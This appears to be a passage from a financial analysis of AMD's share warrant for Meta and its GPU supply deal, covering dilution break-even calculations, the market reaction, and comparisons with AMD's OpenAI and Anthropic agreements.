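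Meta also had its own reasons to buy from AMD. Meta (2026) describes a "portfolio approach" that combines hardware from several partners with MTIA, its own line of AI chips. A company with that strategy wants a serious alternative to Nvidia whether or not it receives shares, but it also has reason to limit purchases from any one supplier, including AMD. The warrant probably got AMD a bigger and faster order from an existing customer, which is valuable, but less so than winning a new one.

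Since then, a chip shortage has also raised doubt about whether AMD needed to offer Meta shares. AMD's managers said in November that demand exceeded supply. If AMD can sell every GPU it makes, it could have sold Meta's GPUs to other customers without offering them shares. But AMD could not be sure of that in February, when the MI450 was still in testing, and the large orders may have helped it secure its current supply.

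### Paying in shares

The warrant lets AMD reward Meta for its orders without spending cash, which AMD needs for wafers, memory and the other parts of its racks. A cash rebate would have used some of that money. If Meta stops buying after the first gigawatt, AMD will owe it at most the first tranche of shares.

AMD could have sold these shares to investors and kept the money, so giving them to Meta costs existing shareholders about as much as giving Meta the cash. If AMD later bought back 160 million shares at $450 to undo the dilution, it would spend $72 billion.

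Scott defends the warrant by arguing that it dilutes existing shareholders only if Meta buys many chips and AMD's share price rises, which would mean AMD is doing well too. AMD therefore gives up much more value if its AI business thrives than if it fails, whereas it might have struggled to pay a fixed cash rebate after a bad year.

This protection was most valuable if AMD doubted its own prospects. A company that fully expected its shares to triple would rather pay $20 billion in cash than hand over shares that would soon be worth $96 billion. AMD may have chosen equity because it was less certain of that rise, because it wanted to keep its cash, or because Meta asked for equity. AMD has not given enough detail to tell which.

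### Ownership and alignment

According to MarketBeat, Su said AMD designed the warrants to be "very, very performance-based", so that both companies benefit if Meta's models succeed and its demand for computing grows. Meta may sell the shares soon after receiving them, which would weaken this shared interest. AMD's best answer is that most of the incentive comes from shares Meta hasn't yet earned and so can't sell.

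Even a long-term stake would only partly align Meta's interests with AMD's, because Meta is also a customer that wants lower prices. If Meta owned 8.9% of AMD and negotiated a $1 billion discount on a chip order, it would keep the full saving, while its share of AMD's lost profit would be only $89 million before tax. Its AMD shares would lose more value if investors concluded that AMD's prices would stay lower, but Meta would usually still want the discount.

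The incentive should work better on projects that help both companies, such as improving ROCm. ABI Research expects the redacted exercise conditions to cover shipment schedules, system integration, regulatory approvals and, most importantly, how well software runs on ROCm. If so, those conditions would be a more direct incentive than the share price for the work AMD wants. ABI recommends that AMD publish some of the conditions to reassure other customers that it is fixing the weaknesses.

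Su told analysts that AMD was making a "big bet on Meta" and that Meta was making one on AMD. Meta's bet is the first gigawatt of chips and the engineering effort around them. The warrant doesn't add to what Meta can lose. If AMD's shares collapse, Meta only misses out on a reward, unlike AMD's existing shareholders, who lose their own money.

### Gains before dilution

In her reply to Arya, Su relied on the price thresholds, which keep the final tranche from vesting until AMD's shares have roughly tripled. If Meta makes its purchases and AMD's shares reach the thresholds, she said, AMD's shareholders "will benefit significantly" and Meta will share in the gain.

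The link between Meta's chip orders and AMD's share price can be weak. In 2026, AMD's shares passed $600 before the company said that Meta had begun testing its Helios racks, and much of the rise probably had causes other than the Meta deal.

The useful comparison is between AMD with the deal and AMD without it. Shareholders benefit from a rise in the share price whatever caused it, but a gain they would have had anyway is no reason to give Meta part of the company. If AMD's shares would have reached $650 without the deal, a shareholder is worse off with the deal at $600, even though the price has tripled.

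### How much value the deal has to add

That comparison has a simple break-even point. Let V be AMD's total value without the deal, N the number of existing shares, and g the proportion by which the deal increases AMD's value. If Meta receives all 160 million shares for almost nothing, existing shareholders gain when:

V(1 + g) / (N + 160 million) > V / N

This simplifies to g > 160 million / N. AMD had 1,630 million shares at the end of January 2026, so the deal has to raise AMD's total value by more than 9.8%. With the November share count, the threshold is 9.7%.

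The next table applies this to AMD's closing price on 23 February, which Fintool reported as $196.60. At that price, the company was worth about $320.5 billion.

| Increase in AMD's total value from the deal | Total value | Value per share after issuing 160 million | Result for existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $336.6 billion | $188 | Lose 4.4% |
| 9.8% | $352.0 billion | $196.60 | Break even |
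| 20% | $384.6 billion | $215 | Gain 9.3% |

If Meta earned only 40 million shares, the break-even would fall to about 2.5%, but AMD would also have sold fewer chips. The break-even for the Meta and OpenAI deals together is 19.6%.

The dollar value of this fixed percentage depends on AMD's share price. In February, 9.8% of AMD was worth $31.5 billion. If AMD's shares are at $600 after it has issued all 160 million, the company will be worth about $1,074 billion, which is $754 billion more than before the announcement. Existing shareholders are better off if the Meta deal caused at least $96 billion of that increase, or roughly an eighth.

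Arya applied a version of this test in his question. He estimated the stock's value at about $30 billion and the deal's net income at $30 billion to $35 billion, and said it looked like "an even swap". Su replied that the deal would raise AMD's earnings per share and that Arya should also consider its effect on AMD's later products.

His $30 billion figure is close to the full market price of the shares, so it overstates the cost, since some shares may never vest. If Meta was certain to buy six gigawatts of chips, the warrant would have cost about $20 billion or somewhat more in February, based on the earlier estimate of $126 for a final-tranche share.

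His profit figure may also be too high. AMD kept 26% of its revenue as adjusted profit in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would have to sell $115 billion to $135 billion of products to make a profit of $30 billion to $35 billion, and most reports suggest the deal is smaller than that.

But the more important issue is how many of the chips Meta would have bought anyway. Arya's figures imply a profit of roughly $5.4 billion per gigawatt:

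| Cost of the warrant in February | Extra purchases needed to cover it | Most Meta could have bought anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 3.7 gigawatts | 2.3 gigawatts |
| $30 billion | 5.5 gigawatts | 0.5 gigawatts |

As an existing customer, Meta could plausibly have bought one or two more gigawatts over five years without any shares. In that case, the deal still pays for itself at the lower cost but not at the higher one. At the higher cost, AMD would also need gains beyond Meta's orders, such as better software or customers who followed Meta's example. Su's answer to Arya relied on such gains, which are the hardest part of the case to measure.

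### The rise on announcement day

AMD's shares rose more than 9%, to $214.89, before the market opened on 24 February, according to Fintool. They were up 8% for the day, SiliconANGLE reports.

The 8% or 9% rise in AMD's share price measures the gain left for each existing share after the dilution investors expected. They could allow for that dilution because AMD published the size of the warrant, the one-cent exercise price and the $600 threshold with the announcement. The 9.8% break-even is the increase in the value of the whole company before any of it goes to Meta, so a smaller rise in the share price doesn't mean investors thought the deal would fall just short of paying for itself.

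The increase in total value implied by an 8% rise therefore depends on what investors thought the warrant would cost:

| What investors expected | Gain for existing shares | Value going to Meta | Implied increase in AMD's total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta would earn no shares | $25.6 billion | $0 | 8% |
| The warrant was worth $10 billion | $25.6 billion | $10 billion | 11% |
| Meta would certainly earn all 160 million | $25.6 billion | $34 billion | 19% |

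In every row, existing shareholders gain 8%. Investors initially judged the deal good for them even after dilution. Morningstar's *AMD: Meta Agrees to Be the Firm's Second Large AI Customer* also raised its estimate of an AMD share's value.

One day's trading is limited evidence, since investors can be wrong. They may also have expected some of the news, as Morningstar did, in which case the price already included part of the benefit. Investors also learned something about AMD's chips from the announcement, as well as about its sales. Briefing.com thought the deal had turned AMD from a challenger into a core partner of one of the largest spenders on AI, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) called it a win in AMD's attempt to catch up with Nvidia.

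The rise in AMD's share price also can't settle Arcuri's question, because investors were comparing the deal with what they had expected before, not with the same order at a lower cost. If Meta would have accepted half as many shares, AMD overpaid even though the price rose.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements

AMD's other large deals are the best available evidence on whether it had to offer equity.

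| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Maximum order | 6 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts |
| First gigawatt due to start | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Equity | OpenAI can earn 160 million AMD shares | Meta can earn 160 million AMD shares | AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic |
| Top price threshold | $600 | $600 | None reported |

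Meta's warrant closely follows OpenAI's. AMD (2025) gave the same reason for the OpenAI warrant in its press release, "to further align strategic interests". One small difference is that AMD mentions "stock performance thresholds" in addition to price targets in its notice of the OpenAI deal, but only price thresholds in its notice of the Meta deal. Another is that OpenAI's first tranche depends on delivery of the first gigawatt, while Meta's depends on shipment.

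The OpenAI contract states the purpose of the shares more directly than the press release does, describing the warrant as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement and an incentive to make "substantial purchases". Contracts often include such language for legal reasons, but here it matches the vesting conditions.

Su denied that AMD had set out to repeat the OpenAI deal with other customers. But the two deals have the same number of shares, exercise price, order size and top threshold, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. It seems more likely that Meta knew what OpenAI had received and saw no reason to accept less. If so, giving OpenAI a warrant made it hard for AMD to refuse Meta one.

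Arcuri asked whether a customer such as Amazon would now want the same terms. In March, Su called warrants "a very special instrument" that AMD used only for "transformational partnerships", MarketBeat reports. She said most customers do not get them, and that she did not expect other buyers of the MI450 series to receive similar ones.

The Anthropic agreement is consistent with that. Anthropic already used AMD's MI355X GPUs, and *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports no warrant. Instead, AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. In return for that money, AMD gets an asset that may rise or fall in value, whereas it gives Meta shares for almost nothing.

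Anthropic's order shows that AMD can sell more than a gigawatt of chips without giving away its own stock. But it doesn't prove that AMD could have done so with Meta in February. Anthropic's order is a third the size of Meta's, and by July AMD could point to OpenAI and Meta as customers. AMD also offered Anthropic something besides chips. AMD probably needed to offer some inducement to get commitments on this scale while Helios was unproven, but there is much less evidence that it needed to offer Meta as many as 160 million shares.

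### The charge of circular financing

Colliander reports that critics see these deals as a sign of how circular the AI boom has become, with companies acting as each other's customers, suppliers and investors. The critics worry that a supplier can use its own money to create demand for its products.

Suppose an oven maker invests $2,000 in a bread company, which uses the money to buy 10 ovens from it. The oven maker reports $2,000 of sales, but that money is its own investment coming back. It has in effect traded the ovens for a stake in the bread company. If the bread company fails, the oven maker loses both its investment and its customer, and the earlier sales will have made its business look healthier than it was.

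Under a warrant, the bread company has to find the $2,000 itself and receives shares afterwards. The oven maker has given a discount but hasn't lent or invested any money, so it doesn't lose cash if its customer fails. ABI Research makes this distinction between Nvidia, which has taken stakes in its customers, and AMD, whose customers earn stakes in it.

On this point, AMD's defenders are mostly right about the Meta warrant. Meta is a large business with its own revenue, and it has to pay for the first gigawatt of chips before it gets any shares. The warrant could help fund later orders if Meta sold its first shares and spent the money on more chips. Even then, the cash would come from the investors who bought the shares, and AMD's existing shareholders would bear the dilution.

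The deal is circular in a looser sense, because news of a large order can raise AMD's share price, which makes the warrant more valuable and gives Meta more reason to order. Disappointing orders can have the opposite effect.

The charge is stronger against the Anthropic deal. In *AMD Beats On Revenue And Earnings* (2026), Prior reports that supporters call that structure an alignment of incentives, while sceptics call it revenue the supplier has partly funded itself. "Partly" is fair, since AMD's $5 billion would cover a quarter of the two-gigawatt order if a gigawatt costs $10 billion, or about 15% if it costs $17 billion.

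Other chip companies have used equity to win orders. Colliander reports that the AI chipmaker Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and that Marvell gave Google the right to buy shares for $12.2 billion. These deals don't show that AMD's was a good bargain.

### AMD's purchase of Meta shares

On 27 October 2026, AMD committed to investing $1 billion in Meta shares. Nvidia committed $3 billion the same day, as part of a wider agreement in which Meta will use more of Nvidia's chips and networking equipment. Both purchases are part of Meta's plan to sell up to $95 billion of stock, according to *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026). Meta had said that the two companies and Broadcom would invest $5 billion in total, so Deutscher infers that Broadcom's share is $1 billion.

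This makes the relationship circular in the more literal sense, because AMD pays Meta for shares and Meta pays AMD for chips. Meta can also earn AMD shares by buying those chips, so each company now has a financial interest in the other.

The amount is too small to finance much of AMD's own sales. It equals about three days of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, or at most a tenth of the price of one gigawatt of chips. Meta also had plenty of other buyers. Investors asked for about five times the number of shares Meta offered in the $25 billion common-stock part of the sale, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina.

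AMD's reasons for taking part are less clear. It announced the investment in a release about its partnership with Meta, so it may have wanted to show commitment to an important customer. It may also have been reluctant to stay out when Nvidia was investing three times as much. The stake gives AMD no obvious advantage over Nvidia as a supplier.

The two companies' interests are also very unequal. A 10% fall in Meta's share price would cost AMD about $100 million on a $1 billion holding. If Meta had earned all 160 million AMD shares, a 10% fall in AMD's price from $450 would cost Meta $7.2 billion. The larger danger for AMD is that investors could lose confidence in Meta's spending on AI, which would reduce the value of AMD's stake and might lead Meta to buy fewer chips.

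### Dependence on a few customers

On the February call, Su said there was "probably only a handful of companies" building at this scale. She meant this as a reason to form close partnerships with them, but the small number also worries some investors.

Prior attributes the growth in AMD's AI chip sales mainly to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, Oracle and a few specialist cloud companies. Su acknowledged on the August results call that demand outside the leading AI developers was on a more ordinary scale. AMD's shares fell nearly 9% in after-hours trading that day, although revenue had risen 50% from a year earlier. Prior blames concern about customer concentration. That was probably one cause, but chip shares had already dropped about 20% from their June peak, and AMD's forecast only matched expectations.

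Prior also argues that none of these customers has shown it can pay for its building plans entirely from its own profits, so AMD's growth depends on their continued access to outside money. Meta's share sale two months later supports this, and the strong demand for the shares showed that Meta could still raise money easily. OpenAI looks like the greater risk because it has no comparable established business.

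Few companies can use a gigawatt of chips, so AMD would depend on a small number of customers even without the warrants. But the warrants give its two largest announced customers a reason to place even more of their orders with AMD. The Anthropic agreement reduces this dependence a little by adding another large buyer.

The warrant would give AMD's shareholders limited protection if Meta stopped buying after the first gigawatt. If the tranches were equal, AMD would avoid issuing about 133 million shares, but it would lose at least $50 billion of possible sales and might be left with supplies it had reserved for those orders. Its share price would probably fall too. At early December prices, a 10% fall would cost existing shareholders about $74 billion, slightly more than the value of Meta's entire potential stake.
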